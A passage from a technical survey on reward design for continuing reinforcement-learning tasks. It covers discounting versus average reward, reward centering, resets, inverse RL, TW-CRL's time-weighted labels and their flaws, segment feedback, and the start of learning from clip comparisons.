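Let $d_\pi(s)$ be the share of time that policy $\pi$ spends in state $s$, $r_\pi(s)$ its expected reward there, and $P_\pi(s,s')$ its probability of moving from $s$ to $s'$. The discounted value of a state is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows:

$$v(s) = r_\pi(s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P_\pi(s,s')\, v(s')$$

Multiply both sides by $d_\pi(s)$ and sum over all states:

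$$\sum_s d_\pi(s)\, v(s) = \sum_s d_\pi(s)\, r_\pi(s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} \Big( \sum_s d_\pi(s) P_\pi(s,s') \Big) v(s')$$

The first term on the right is the average reward $\bar r$. The bracket equals $d_\pi(s')$, because one more step leaves a stationary distribution unchanged. The last term is therefore $\gamma$ times the left side, which gives

$$\sum_s d_\pi(s)\, v(s) = \frac{\bar r}{1-\gamma}$$

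At $\gamma = 0.99$, the delivery robot's value is 91.67 when working and 83.26 when stuck. It works ten minutes in every eleven, so the average of these values, weighted by time in each state, is 90.91. This equals the robot's average reward divided by $1 - \gamma = 0.01$.

The discount factor multiplies every policy's score by the same amount, so it has no effect on which policy scores best. A discounting algorithm can still fail to maximise the average reward, because the weights $d_\pi$ change with the policy. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, estimates the discounted value of each action and picks the highest in each state separately, without accounting for how that choice changes the time spent in other states. At the fork with $\gamma = 0.8$, it goes left and earns half of what it could.

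### A discount factor close enough to 1

One fix is to raise the discount factor until the agent goes right. Grand-Clément and Petrik prove that this works in any problem with finitely many states and actions. A policy's value from a given state is a ratio of two polynomials in $\gamma$, so two policies' values can cross at only finitely many discount factors, unless they are always equal. There are finitely many deterministic policies, so there is a last crossing below 1. The ranking never changes above that crossing, and every policy that is optimal under discounting also has the best average reward. Grand-Clément and Petrik call the threshold at which this begins the Blackwell discount factor, after the mathematician David Blackwell. The threshold is 0.84 at the fork.

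The threshold is hard to find. Grand-Clément and Petrik show that the best policy can change any number of times as $\gamma$ rises, at any discount factors one chooses. In one of their examples, one action gives a reward of 1 immediately, while another gives 0, then 6, then -8. The first is better when $\gamma$ is below 1/4, the second between 1/4 and 1/2, and the first again above 1/2. So if an agent behaves the same at 0.9 and 0.99, that is encouraging but does not prove that the threshold is below 0.9.

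They also give a bound that always suffices. Suppose that all probabilities and rewards are fractions with denominator $m$, and that the numerators of the rewards are at most $r_\infty$ in size. For $|S|$ states, a discount factor of $1-\eta$ is enough, where

$$\eta = \frac{1}{2N^{N/2+2}(L+1)^N}, \qquad N = 2|S|-1, \qquad L = 2|S|\, r_\infty\, m^{2|S|}\, 4^{|S|}$$

For a problem as small as the delivery robot's, with two states, probabilities in whole percentages and rewards of 0 or 1, $\eta$ is about $4 \times 10^{-38}$. Ordinary computer arithmetic rounds a discount factor this close to 1 to exactly 1. The bound covers the worst case. The true threshold is usually far lower, but it depends on dynamics the designer may not know. The theorem also assumes the agent can choose separately in every state, so the objection about function approximation still stands.

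Large discount factors also make learning harder. Wan and colleagues raised the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.999 in 15 simulated robot tasks with four common algorithms: soft actor-critic (SAC), DDPG, TD3 and PPO. Performance fell for most combinations of task and algorithm. On one humanoid task, SAC's margin over a random policy shrank by 68 percent. The main exception was Swimmer, a snake-like robot, on which TD3 and SAC both improved several-fold.

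### Reward centering

Much of this difficulty comes from the size of the numbers. Each discounted value contains the same large constant, and the agent has to learn it separately for every state:

$$v(s) = \frac{\bar r}{1-\gamma} + \tilde v(s) + e(s)$$

Here $\tilde v(s)$ is the differential value, and the error $e(s)$ goes to zero as $\gamma$ approaches 1. Only the differences between states help the agent choose. For the delivery robot, these differences are small and change little from one row of the table to the next, while the constant grows tenfold.

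| $\gamma$ | Value when working | Value when stuck | Shared constant | Working, minus constant | Stuck, minus constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9.55 | 4.52 | 9.09 | 0.46 | -4.57 |
| 0.99 | 91.67 | 83.26 | 90.91 | 0.76 | -7.65 |
| 0.999 | 909.91 | 900.89 | 909.09 | 0.82 | -8.20 |

At $\gamma = 0.999$, an error of 1 percent in estimating either value could hide the whole difference between working and being stuck.

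*Reward Centering* (Naik, Wan and colleagues, 2024) removes the constant by subtracting an estimate of the average reward from every reward.

1. Start the average-reward estimate $\bar R$ at zero.
2. After a step from $S$ to $S'$ that pays $R$, compute the prediction error $\delta = (R - \bar R) + \gamma V(S') - V(S)$.
3. Change the value estimate $V(S)$ by $\alpha\delta$, where $\alpha$ is a small step size.
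4. Update $\bar R$, either by moving it a little towards $R$ (simple centering) or by adding a small multiple of $\delta$ (value-based centering).

The two versions differ when the agent learns about one policy while following another, as Q-learning does. Simple centering then estimates the average reward of the policy the agent is following. In a seven-state test, the policy being learned had an average reward of 0.25, but the simple estimate settled near 0.5 because the agent was moving right more often. The value-based estimate stayed much closer to 0.25. An error of $k$ in the estimate shifts every value by $k/(1-\gamma)$, so at $\gamma = 0.99$ the simple estimate's error of about 0.25 shifts every value by about 25.

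Naik and colleagues tested value-based centering on a queueing task, where an agent with a limited number of servers accepts or rejects jobs with rewards of 1, 2, 4 or 8. At $\gamma = 0.999$, standard Q-learning's values reached about 1,434, compared with 0.51 with centering. Standard Q-learning got worse as $\gamma$ approached 1, while the centered version did not.

Centering also removes the effect of a reward offset, a constant added to every reward, and this may be its more important benefit for learned rewards. Human comparisons often leave the offset undetermined, and a large one can stop the agent from finding the best policy. When Wan and colleagues added 100 to every reward, nearly all their combinations of task and algorithm failed badly, and several did worse than acting at random. Value-based centering completely prevented this. A designer who fits a reward to comparisons should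 therefore center it before judging whether it works.

Centering improved or preserved performance in all the tasks Wan and colleagues tried, though SAC's average gain of 158 percent comes almost entirely from Swimmer. Even with centering, a very large discount factor did some harm, which it had not done in the smaller tests by Naik and colleagues. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and The Tale of Two Temporal Difference Errors* (2026) adds that value-based centering can become unstable as networks get deeper, depending on which of two versions of the prediction error updates the average. Simple centering is in theory the wrong choice for algorithms like SAC, but it worked surprisingly well in Wan and colleagues' tests, so it is a sensible fallback.

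Centering can change how policies rank in a task that ends, because it adds an offset to the reward at every step. For instance, a reward of -1 per step would become zero. De Asis, Elsayed and He (2026) prove in *Extending Differential Temporal Difference Methods For Episodic Problems* that a generalised form preserves the ranking when episodes end. This could help a designer whose training runs sometimes terminate even though the task itself never ends.

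### What resets do for the learner

Even with a suitable objective, an agent may fail because nothing returns it to a useful state. Wan and colleagues built 21 continuing tasks to study this. Five simulated robot tasks had no resets, five reset the robot when it fell or flipped, and five let the agent request a reset. The other six were Atari games that restarted when the player ran out of lives. Each algorithm had ten runs of 3 million steps on the robot tasks.

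In the five tasks without resets, they tried random resets at probabilities of 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001 per step. The table compares the best of these three with no resets, as a percentage change in the agent's margin over a random policy.

| Task | DDPG | TD3 | SAC | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 370 | 465 | 1,384 | 9 |
| HumanoidStandup | 35 | 47 | 201 | 13 |
| Ant (modified) | 37 | 46 | 150 | 34 |
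| Reacher | n/a | 0.6 | 5 | 3 |
| Pusher | 2 | -1 | -0.4 | 0.4 |

The largest percentages partly reflect how little the agents had learned without resets. No algorithm performed reasonably in most runs of the first three tasks. Resets made little difference in Reacher and Pusher, where a new target or object position appeared at regular intervals anyway.

Wan and colleagues found a second cause besides the poor posture that trapped the humanoid. In Swimmer, the agent had explored too widely. One of its angles had no upper or lower limit and drifted from 0 to -50 radians during the first million steps, so the agent kept seeing new values. When they converted the angles to lie within a single turn, without changing the physics, SAC improved by 1,027 percent and DDPG by 1,608 percent. This conversion needs no resets, so a designer can do the same on a real machine. Any reading that can grow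 forever, such as total distance travelled, is worth checking for the same problem.

The scores for random resets seem to come from runs with resets still on, so they don't show how the agents would do without resets. Zhou, Schwab and Ngampruetikorn (2026) switched resets off for testing in *Stochastic Resetting Accelerates Reinforcement Learning Beyond Random Search*. During training, their resets moved the agent back to the start, but the agent learned nothing from the jump itself. In a grid world, the agent learned the shortest path sooner with resets, partly because it reached the goal more often and partly because information about the reward spread back to the start faster along shorter routes.

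In a second grid, wind sometimes blew the agent off a cliff. Random resets sped up learning without changing the final route. Lowering the discount factor produced a longer, safer route and did not speed up learning. Unlike discounting, resets can therefore aid training without changing the objective. On a harder version of mountain car, resets helped only when the reward was rare and the goal was difficult to find. All of these tasks had goals, so the results are indirect evidence for tasks that never end.

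When the task itself includes resets, the size of the reset penalty matters. Wan and colleagues trained the walking humanoid with penalties of 1 and 100 per reset. With SAC, the larger penalty cut resets from about 215 to 2 per 10,000 steps, while the reward before penalties barely fell, from 7.64 to 7.61 per step. Agents evidently didn't need to fall often to get a high reward. But DDPG and TD3 got much less reward on Ant with the larger penalty, so the designer has to tune it. Letting the agent decide when to reset sometimes helped, but all four algorithms did considerably worse on the humanoid.

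*Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic* shows that old reward functions may also need repair. Hopper's standard reward function gives a reward for forward speed, plus 1 for every step the agent stays up. Once a fall no longer ended the run, the agent could get a higher average reward by diving forward, falling and starting again. Removing the constant and subtracting 500 for each fall restored hopping. In Reacher, a robot arm has to touch a target, and the reward function penalized its distance from that target. If touching the target made a new one appear farther away, the arm did better by hovering close to the target. Rewarding only touches, with 100 for each, fixed this.

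Even with that repair, the arm failed or learned much more slowly in most of ten runs without regular resets. It often sat still or pressed against the limit of a joint. The study traced this to the value estimates, which kept steering the arm towards the same few states. Two changes recovered the lost performance in simulation: layer normalisation, which keeps the signals inside the network on a similar scale, and making the actions more random whenever the average reward stopped rising. On a real robot arm, only the added randomness worked, and layer normalisation led to emergency stops. Each method had only one reported run there, so the result is suggestive at best.

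### Learning a reward under the average-reward criterion

So far the reward has been given. Inverse reinforcement learning instead infers it from demonstrations. Most such methods assume that the expert discounts future rewards and that the learner knows the expert's discount factor. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with the Average Reward Criterion* (Wu, Ke and Wu, 2023) drops both assumptions.

Their method describes each state and action by a list of features, such as speed or energy use. It looks for a policy whose long-run average of each feature matches the expert's. Many policies may match, so it chooses the most random of them to avoid adding preferences that the demonstrations don't support. The method doesn't use success labels or final states.

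This leads to two nested problems. The inner one is to find the policy with the highest average reward, plus a bonus for randomness, under the current guess at the reward. The outer one is to improve the guess. With $\theta$ for the adjustable parameters of the reward $r_\theta$, the outer update is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha \Big( \mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}[\nabla r_\theta(s,a)] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{agent}}[\nabla r_\theta(s,a)] \Big)$$

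Wu and colleagues' algorithm, Inverse Policy Mirror Descent (IPMD), raises the reward for what the expert does more often than the agent and lowers it for what the agent does more often. Fully optimizing the policy before each reward update would be slow, so IPMD updates its estimates of differential value, improves the policy once, and then adjusts the reward. Wu and colleagues prove that the algorithm approaches a stationary point, where small changes to the reward bring no improvement. This need not be the best reward overall.

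The proof assumes that, under every policy, the distribution of states settles into the same long-run distribution wherever the agent starts. This is stricter than the weakly communicating condition, which only requires that some policy can connect the states. A delivery robot that could choose to stay parked forever in either of two places would violate the proof's assumption.

Wu and colleagues compared IPMD with IQ-Learn, which discounts future rewards, and f-IRL, which was designed for tasks of limited length. They used five simulated robots and averaged the results over five runs.

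| Robot | IQ-Learn | f-IRL | IPMD | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,909 | 3,083 | 3,564 | 4,115 |
| Half-Cheetah | 9,132 | 11,259 | 12,634 | 15,467 |
| Walker | 5,155 | 5,378 | 5,423 | 5,323 |
| Ant | 3,486 | 5,460 | 4,053 | 5,783 |
| Humanoid | 661 | 3,580 | 7,379 | 7,137 |

IPMD scored highest on every benchmark except Ant. Wu and colleagues could not reproduce IQ-Learn's published result on Humanoid, so IPMD's lead over IQ-Learn there may be overstated. However, in all of these standard benchmarks except Half-Cheetah, a fall normally ends the run. This may have contributed to the scores, and there was no constant-reward control to rule it out.

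They also tested whether IPMD recovered the expert's reward in Pendulum, where the agent balances a rod, and in a lunar lander task. They measured the difference between the largest and smallest errors, which ignores any constant offset. IPMD came closer to the expert's reward than IQ-Learn in both tasks. The Pendulum result is more relevant to continuing tasks because Pendulum has no natural ending, but it is a very small problem.

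### Whether demonstrations reveal the time horizon

It is still an assumption that an expert maximises the average reward. A person who takes the left route at the fork might be impatient or might not value the reward on the right, and the behaviour alone cannot show which. If the reward can depend on the action, giving 0 to whatever the demonstrator did in each state and -1 to every other action makes the demonstrator optimal at every discount factor and under the average reward.

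Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*, get further by ruling out such rewards and assuming that the reward depends only on the state. They also assume that several experts share this reward but plan over different horizons. For instance, doctors may agree on what is good for a patient but differ in how quickly they take the patient off a ventilator. If the learner assumes the wrong discount factors, it may find no reward that explains all the experts' behavior, or one that fits perfectly but is wrong. In their experiments with more than two experts, only a small set of discount factors allowed any reward to fit, so the data were largely enough to identify both the discount factors and the reward. If the experts don't actually share a reward, the algorithm may wrongly attribute differences in their rewards to different discount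 factors.

Even when the expert's horizon is known, it may not be the best one to use for learning. Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2023), in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider an expert with discount factor $\gamma_0$ and a learner that uses a smaller one, $\hat\gamma$. With $N$ demonstrated state-action pairs and rewards between 0 and $R_{\max}$, they prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$ the learner's loss of value is at most

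$$\frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\hat\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2N}\log\frac{|S|\,|\Pi_{\hat\gamma}|}{2\delta}} \;+\; \frac{\gamma_0-\hat\gamma}{(1-\gamma_0)(1-\hat\gamma)}R_{\max}$$

$|\Pi_{\hat\gamma}|$ is the number of different policies that could be optimal at $\hat\gamma$. A longer horizon allows more of them, which makes it easier for the learner to fit chance features of a small set of demonstrations, so the first term grows. The second term is the loss from planning less far ahead than the expert. With little data, an intermediate horizon can give the best result, and experiments on four tasks were consistent with this.

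The bound gives no useful guarantee for an expert who weighs all future rewards equally. Multiplying it by $1-\gamma_0$ turns it into a loss per step, and as $\gamma_0$ approaches 1 the second term approaches $R_{\max}$, the largest loss possible. A short horizon may still work for such an expert, but the designer has to test it. Xu and colleagues choose the horizon by cross-validation, fitting a reward at each candidate discount factor and checking how well the resulting policy predicts held-out demonstrations. The designer should then keep the chosen discount factor with the reward, because the same reward may produce different behaviour with another discount factor.

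## Labelling windows of an endless run as success or failure

Once the designer has decided how to add up rewards, the agent still needs a reward function. The option that requires the fewest additions to existing methods is to give the endless run artificial endings by cutting the recording into windows of equal length. The designer labels each window a success or a failure, then applies a method built for tasks that end. Time-weighted contrastive reward learning (TW-CRL), by Li and colleagues, includes instructions for doing this, and its assumptions are explicit enough that we can check whether they hold for a run that never ends.

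### From a verdict to a reward for every state

TW-CRL starts from runs of $T$ steps, each marked as a success or a failure. It models each run as an absorbing Markov chain, which ends in a goal state if the run succeeds and in a trap state if it fails. The later a state appears in a failed run, the more likely it is to be a trap state, and the same holds for goal states in successful runs.

To turn this into a number, suppose the agent has the same chance $k$ of falling into a trap at every step. The chance that it is still free after $t$ steps is $(1-k)^t$. If the run is known to have ended in a trap by step $T$, the probability that the agent was already trapped at step $t$ is

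$$P(\text{trapped by } t) = \frac{1-(1-k)^t}{1-(1-k)^T}$$

Li and colleagues found that an exponentially rising chance suited their tasks best. They replaced $k$ with a function $f$ that climbs from 0 at the start to 1 at step $T$, and they dropped the denominator:

$$f(t) = \frac{e^{\alpha t}-1}{e^{\alpha T}-1}, \qquad w(t) = 1-\big(1-f(t)\big)^t$$

The designer sets $\alpha$, and a larger value pushes the weight towards the end of the run. Each state in a successful run gets the label $+w(t)$, and each state in a failed run gets $-w(t)$. A neural network $r_\phi$ then learns to predict the labels $y_t$ by minimising the squared error over all $N$ recorded states:

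$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_t \big(r_\phi(s_t) - y_t\big)^2$$

When a state occurs several times, the prediction with the smallest squared error is the average of its labels. A state that often appears late in successful runs therefore gets a high reward, and one that appears late equally often in successful and failed runs gets a reward near zero.

The training loop repeats four steps:

1. Label every state in the data. At first the data contain only successful demonstrations.
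2. Fit the reward network to the labels.
3. Train the policy on the learned reward. Li and colleagues used the algorithm TD3.
4. Run the policy, add its new successes and failures to the data, and start again.

### An error in the weight

The formula $(1-k)^t$ multiplies $t$ equal factors, one for each step. If the chance changes from step to step, the factors differ, and the correct probability is

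$$P(\text{trapped by } t) = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{t}\big(1-f(i)\big)$$

The denominator is omitted because $f(T)=1$ makes it equal to 1. The TW-CRL weight instead applies the current value of $f$ to every earlier step, even though the chance was lower then, so it overstates the probability. The table compares the two for $T=10$ and $\alpha=0.5$.

| Step | $f$ | TW-CRL weight | Correct product |
|---|---|---|---|
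| 1 | 0.004 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.012 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.024 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 0.043 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 0.076 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| 6 | 0.129 | 0.56 | 0.26 |
| 7 | 0.218 | 0.82 | 0.42 |
| 8 | 0.364 | 0.97 | 0.63 |
| 9 | 0.604 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 1.000 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

At step 5 the weight is more than twice the probability it is supposed to equal. This mismatch may not hurt performance, since the weight still rises from 0 to 1 and the designer tunes $\alpha$ for each task anyway. But it makes $w$ a rule of thumb, so the derivation gives no reason to trust it in a different kind of task.

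Only steps very close to the end of the run get much weight. With the maze settings ($\alpha=2$, $T=300$), the weight exceeds one half only in the last four steps. This suits a maze because an agent that reaches the goal stays there until time runs out, and a trapped agent cannot get out. The last four steps therefore contain exactly the states the reward has to distinguish.

### Results in mazes and on simulated robots

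Li and colleagues built two mazes with hidden traps. TrapMaze-v1 has a gap in a wall that works as a shortcut, which TrapMaze-v2 lacks. Each maze came with 35 successful demonstrations. They compared TW-CRL with six other methods on these mazes and six other tasks, with five training runs per method. The table gives the average returns they reported, which are comparable only within a row.

| Task | TW-CRL | Best other method |
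|---|---|---|
| U-Maze (no traps) | 273 | 208 |
| TrapMaze-v1 | 253 | 196 |
| TrapMaze-v2 | 201 | 114 |
| MountainCar | 94.2 | 94.0 |
| HumanoidStandup | 144.69 | 135.39 |
| Ant | 24.26 | 18.72 |
| PandaReach | -5.98 | -5.97 |
| PandaPush | -34.9 | -76.1 |

The clearest gains are in the mazes and in PandaPush, where a robot arm pushes an object to a target. In an earlier version of the paper, TW-CRL reached the goal in 94 and 89 percent of runs in the two trap mazes, against 82 and 52 percent for the best alternative. In TrapMaze-v1 it also found the shortcut, which no demonstration had used. Li and colleagues attribute this to the weights, which keep the labels of early states near zero and so leave the agent free to try other routes.

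To test the weights, they replaced $\pm w(t)$ with a flat $+1$ or $-1$ for every state. The agent then learned more slowly and ended with a lower return in both trap mazes, and the difference was larger in TrapMaze-v2. Using only successes or only failures also slowed learning. These tests covered only the two mazes, so they don't show whether time weights help in a task without a goal.

HumanoidStandup comes closer to such a task. According to Gymnasium's *Humanoid Standup* page, the simulated figure starts on the ground and has to stand up and stay standing. The run never terminates, but the software truncates it after 1,000 steps. TW-CRL beat the best alternative by 7 percent. But a good run goes from lying to standing and stays there, so its late states are its best ones, as in a maze.

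Ant, a four-legged walker, has no final posture to reach, and TW-CRL's lead was about 30 percent. Gymnasium rewards Ant for moving forward and adds 1 point for every step in a healthy position, so part of the return could come from staying upright. Early stopping may also have helped, since an Ant run ends by default when the robot becomes unhealthy, as the source code of the MushroomRL library shows.

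### Cutting the run and setting a threshold

For a continuing task, Li and colleagues truncate each run at $T$ steps and add up its rewards. The run counts as a success if the total reaches a threshold and as a failure otherwise. The labels and the training loop stay the same.

Applying this rule requires the return of every window, including those the agent produces during training. In a simulated benchmark, the built-in reward function provides these returns, but a designer who needs to learn a reward usually has no such function. Suppose an hour of the delivery robot's work counts as a success if the robot was working for at least 50 minutes. Someone has to count the working minutes to apply the rule, and could then reward each working minute directly.

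The rule makes more sense when the designer knows only totals. A depot may record how many parcels arrived in each shift without recording which minutes of driving helped. A person could also watch a window and judge it a success or failure without using a number, in which case that person decides where the threshold lies. In both cases the designer has information about whole windows and needs to spread it over the steps.

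TW-CRL's weights distribute a window's label poorly across its steps, because the return comes from all of the steps while the weights concentrate the label on the last few. With the settings that Li and colleagues used for Ant ($\alpha=0.1$, $T=1000$), the weight exceeds one half in about the last 72 steps and stays below 0.01 for the first 880. If the robot walks well for 900 steps and then stumbles for 100, the window may be labelled a success, and the stumbling steps then get the high labels.

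The assumptions behind the absorbing chain also fail, because nothing absorbs the agent at the cut and the next window starts where the last one stopped. A delivery robot driving down a corridor can get a label of 1 just before the cut and a label near 0 one step later, although its situation has not changed.

The threshold also has to rise as the agent improves. A high threshold makes nearly every window fail at first, but with a low one, a competent agent soon passes in every window, and the only failures left in the data come from an earlier, weaker policy. Li and colleagues acknowledge that performance depends heavily on the weight function and the threshold, and that the designer has to retune both for each task. Their tables of settings list $\alpha$ and $T$ for every task but no threshold.

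They also write that the method does not easily apply to highly repetitive or back-and-forth movement, such as that of the simulated runners Humanoid and HalfCheetah. This limits its use for many continuing tasks, because a delivery round, a pump cycle and a walking gait all pass through the same states repeatedly.

### A run that alternates between two states

The smallest repetitive task shows what goes wrong. A robot alternates between picking up a parcel (state A) and dropping one off (state B), and a window of ten steps counts as a success. With $T=10$ and $\alpha=0.5$, A falls on the odd steps and B on the even ones. The average labels are

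$$\begin{aligned} \text{A:} &\quad (0.00+0.07+0.33+0.82+1.00)/5 \approx 0.44 \\ \text{B:} &\quad (0.02+0.16+0.56+0.97+1.00)/5 \approx 0.54 \end{aligned}$$

B gets the higher reward only because the window ends on it. If the window starts one step later, A gets 0.54 and B gets 0.44. The correct product from the earlier table doesn't help, since it gives A 0.29 and B 0.40, the same gap.

The gap can change what the agent does. Alternating earns an average of 0.49 per step under the first set of labels, so a robot that can wait at the drop-off point earns more by staying there. With the other starting point, it would earn more by staying at the pick-up point.

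If the windows start at random times, both states average 0.49 and the labels give no information about either one. This is the right result, because a run that only alternates between the two states contains no evidence about which is worth more.

A fixed starting point does more harm when the cycle is long compared with the heavily weighted stretch. With the Ant settings, that stretch covers dozens of alternations between A and B, so their average labels would differ by only about 0.001 around a mean of 0.075. This may be one reason TW-CRL could cope with Ant's gait. Over a delivery round of several hundred steps, the labels don't average out this way, and only the final part of the round would get a sizeable label.

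### Evidence from progress models

TW-CRL's weights, like the labels used to train many robot reward models, treat elapsed time as a stand-in for progress. In *Rethink Before You Execute*, Ye, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested what happens to such labels when scenes recur. They trained a monitor to estimate a robot's progress on its task, using the fraction of the run that had passed as the label. This worked on a simple drink-fetching task. They then played each recording forwards and then backwards as one sequence, so that the robot completed the task and then appeared to undo it. A scene 20 percent of the way through the sequence appeared again at 80 percent.

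The monitor's estimates showed no correlation with the labels. Each scene's two labels average one half, so no estimate based on the scene alone can fit them. The monitor also received the step number, which it could have used to fit the labels perfectly, but the resulting reward would not have been useful because the agent cannot influence the step number. Ye and colleagues conclude that time-based labels are valid only if no scene recurs. For periodic tasks they suggest, but did not test, labelling each phase separately from 0 to 1 or using labels based on what the scene means.

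*UR-VC* (2026) identifies two further problems with time labels. The same physical state gets a lower label in a slow run than in a fast one, and time keeps advancing while a robot stalls or undoes its own work. *UR-VC* corrects the labels by averaging them over matching states from different runs. This suits its test task of flattening and folding, which proceeds in one direction. On the alternating robot, averaging over random windows would remove the difference between the labels for A and B. The survey *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) reports that most of the models it evaluated track elapsed time rather than the state of the task when the two diverge.

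Telling a progress model which step of the task it is in can greatly reduce its error. *ProgressCompass* (2026) tested five such models on tasks that included moving interchangeable blocks off a mat and back. Once a block had returned, the scene showed no sign of the move, so the progress estimates fell back instead of accumulating. Supplying the current step cut the five models' error by about four fifths. The gain was much smaller when the models had to infer where each step ended. For a standing task, a designer could often read the phase from the controller, which tracks whether the robot is collecting or delivering. This resolves the confusion between phases but doesn't establish how much each phase is worth.

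### Cutting where the cycle repeats

A designer can also cut the run at meaningful points. Subramanian and Mahajan (2018), in *Renewal Monte Carlo*, object to truncating an endless run at arbitrary points, and instead cut it each time the agent returns to a chosen start state. What happens after a return does not depend on what happened before it, so the cycles are independent samples of the same process as long as the policy stays the same. *Loop Estimator for Discounted Values in Markov Reward Processes* (2020) uses the same property to estimate state values from a single run.

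If $\mathsf{R}$ is the expected discounted reward in one cycle and $\mathsf{T}$ the expected discounted number of steps, the value of a policy from the start state is

$$J = \frac{\mathsf{R}}{(1-\gamma)\,\mathsf{T}}$$

As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the ratio $\mathsf{R}/\mathsf{T}$ becomes the reward per cycle divided by the steps per cycle, which is the average reward. A cycle should therefore be judged by its length as well as its total reward. Suppose one round delivers two parcels in 10 minutes and another delivers three in 20 minutes. A threshold on the total could label only the longer round a success, although it delivers fewer parcels per minute. A better rule subtracts the reward the robot would normally earn in the same time. If the robot averages 0.17 parcels per minute, the short round is 0.3 parcels above average and the long one is 0.4 below.

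Cutting the run by cycle makes time-weighted labels consistent from one window to the next, but they still depend on where the designer decided that a cycle begins. If the alternating robot's run is cut before every A, each window has two steps, and with $\alpha=0.5$ the labels are 0.38 for A and 1 for B. Cutting before every B reverses the labels. In a delivery round that starts and ends at the depot, driving home would get the most credit.

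The other drawbacks come from requiring the agent to return to the start state. Subramanian and Mahajan assume that under every policy the agent keeps returning there, in finite time on average. A delivery robot that gets stuck for good never finishes its cycle, so its worst failure would never get a label unless the designer added a time limit. Exact returns are also rare in a large state space. Subramanian and Mahajan offer a version that accepts any state close enough to the start, but the designer has to decide what counts as close. A robot at the depot with a flat battery is in a different state from one with a full battery, even if the camera image is the same.

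### Overlapping windows and flat weights

With overlapping windows, the designer doesn't have to find a cycle. If a window starts at every step, each state appears at every position in some window, so the effect of where the run is cut averages out. This requires many more labels, which hardly matters if a computer adds up a known return, but a person would have to judge ten times as many ten-step windows. Those labels would also add much less information than their number suggests, since neighbouring windows share nine of their ten steps.

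Flat weights are simpler. They give every state in a successful window $+1$ and every state in a failed window $-1$, regardless of its position. All the information then comes from the difference between successful and failed windows. To see how much information remains in the delivery robot example, suppose a window counts as a success if the robot never gets stuck during it. The table gives the average label of each state over a long run.

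| Window length | Windows that succeed | Average label, working | Average label, stuck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 83% | 0.83 | -1 |
| 1 hour | 50% | 0.11 | -1 |
| 4 hours | 8% | -0.82 | -1 |

The labels rank the two states correctly at every window length. Working gets a negative reward in the last row, but this is harmless because adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change which policy is best in a continuing task. However, the gap between the states shrinks from 1.83 to 0.18 as the window gets longer, because a single breakdown gives the whole window a label of $-1$, even if the rest of it was good work. With longer windows, the network therefore needs more data to learn the difference.

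Time weights would not help here. With random cuts, they multiply both averages by the same number (0.49 for ten-minute windows at $\alpha=0.5$) and leave most of the early steps with almost no influence. Flat labels did worse in the maze, which is consistent with this because the end of a maze run, unlike a random cut, carries extra information.

### Grading windows instead of splitting them in two

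A pass or fail label doesn't record how good or bad a window was. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback* (Du, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) determines the effect of losing this information by dividing each run into segments of equal length and comparing two kinds of feedback. With sum feedback, the learner sees the segment's partial return $R$, which is the sum of its rewards, plus noise. With binary feedback, it sees a thumbs up with probability $1/(1+e^{-R})$ and a thumbs down otherwise.

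They measure how much reward the agent loses while it learns, compared with the best policy. For segments of $L$ steps and rewards between $-r_{\max}$ and $r_{\max}$, their bound for binary feedback contains the factor

$$e^{L\, r_{\max}/2}$$

With $r_{\max}=1$, this factor is about 150 for ten-step segments and 22,000 for twenty-step segments. Du and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can avoid this kind of exponential growth in the worst case. With sum feedback, segment length makes almost no difference.

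Long segments push the judge's verdict towards certainty. If a good ten-step segment earns 10 and a slightly worse one earns 8, the judge rejects the good one about once in 22,000 times and the other about once in 3,000, so the learner sees almost only approvals for both. This happens when the judge compares each segment with a fixed zero. A judge who approves only segments that beat the agent's recent average would keep rejecting a fair share of them, which should reduce the problem, but the standard then has to move as the agent improves.

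In *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found the same contrast in tasks with too many states to list separately. For binary feedback, they also let the algorithm choose where to cut based on the states it had seen, but this brought little benefit, and segments of equal length gave the best bound. Natural cycle boundaries may therefore matter less when the learner fits the total reward of a window, because that total doesn't depend on the order of the steps. Both papers study runs of fixed length that restart afterwards, so applying their results to one endless run takes some extrapolation.

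To use graded windows, the designer replaces the label for each state with a target for the whole window. If window $i$ has score $G_i$, the network minimises

$$\sum_i \Big( \sum_{t \in \text{window } i} r_\phi(s_t) - G_i \Big)^2$$

For the alternating robot, a ten-step window always contains five A's and five B's, so its score depends only on the sum of their rewards. A nine-step window contains one more of whichever state it starts with. If A is worth 0 and B is worth 1, a nine-step window scores 4 when it starts with A and 5 when it starts with B, and the network can learn both rewards from these scores. Varying the window length therefore gives the designer information that no choice of time weights could.

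The scores must be accurate enough to show a difference of one in five and must mean the same thing in every window. A parcel counter or an electricity meter can provide such scores. A person would find it much harder to do so, because they would have to apply the same scale to a quiet hour on Monday and a busy one on Friday.

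## Learning from comparisons of short stretches of behaviour

Comparing two clips is easier than scoring windows on a fixed scale, because the person sees both clips at once. *Pref-guide* (Ji and Chen, 2025) makes live feedback steadier by turning the scores a person gives while watching an agent into comparisons within short windows, so slow changes in the person's standards do less harm. Comparisons also don't require the task to end, so they suit continuing tasks. Their main weakness is that a clip doesn't show what happens after it.

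### How clips become a reward

Most later work builds on the method that Christiano and colleagues used for simulated robots and Atari games. It runs three processes at once:

1. The agent acts, and a standard learning algorithm improves its policy under the current learned reward.
2. The program selects pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and shows them to a person. The person picks the better clip, marks the two as equal or declines to compare them.
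3. The program refits the reward function, a neural network, to all the comparisons so far.

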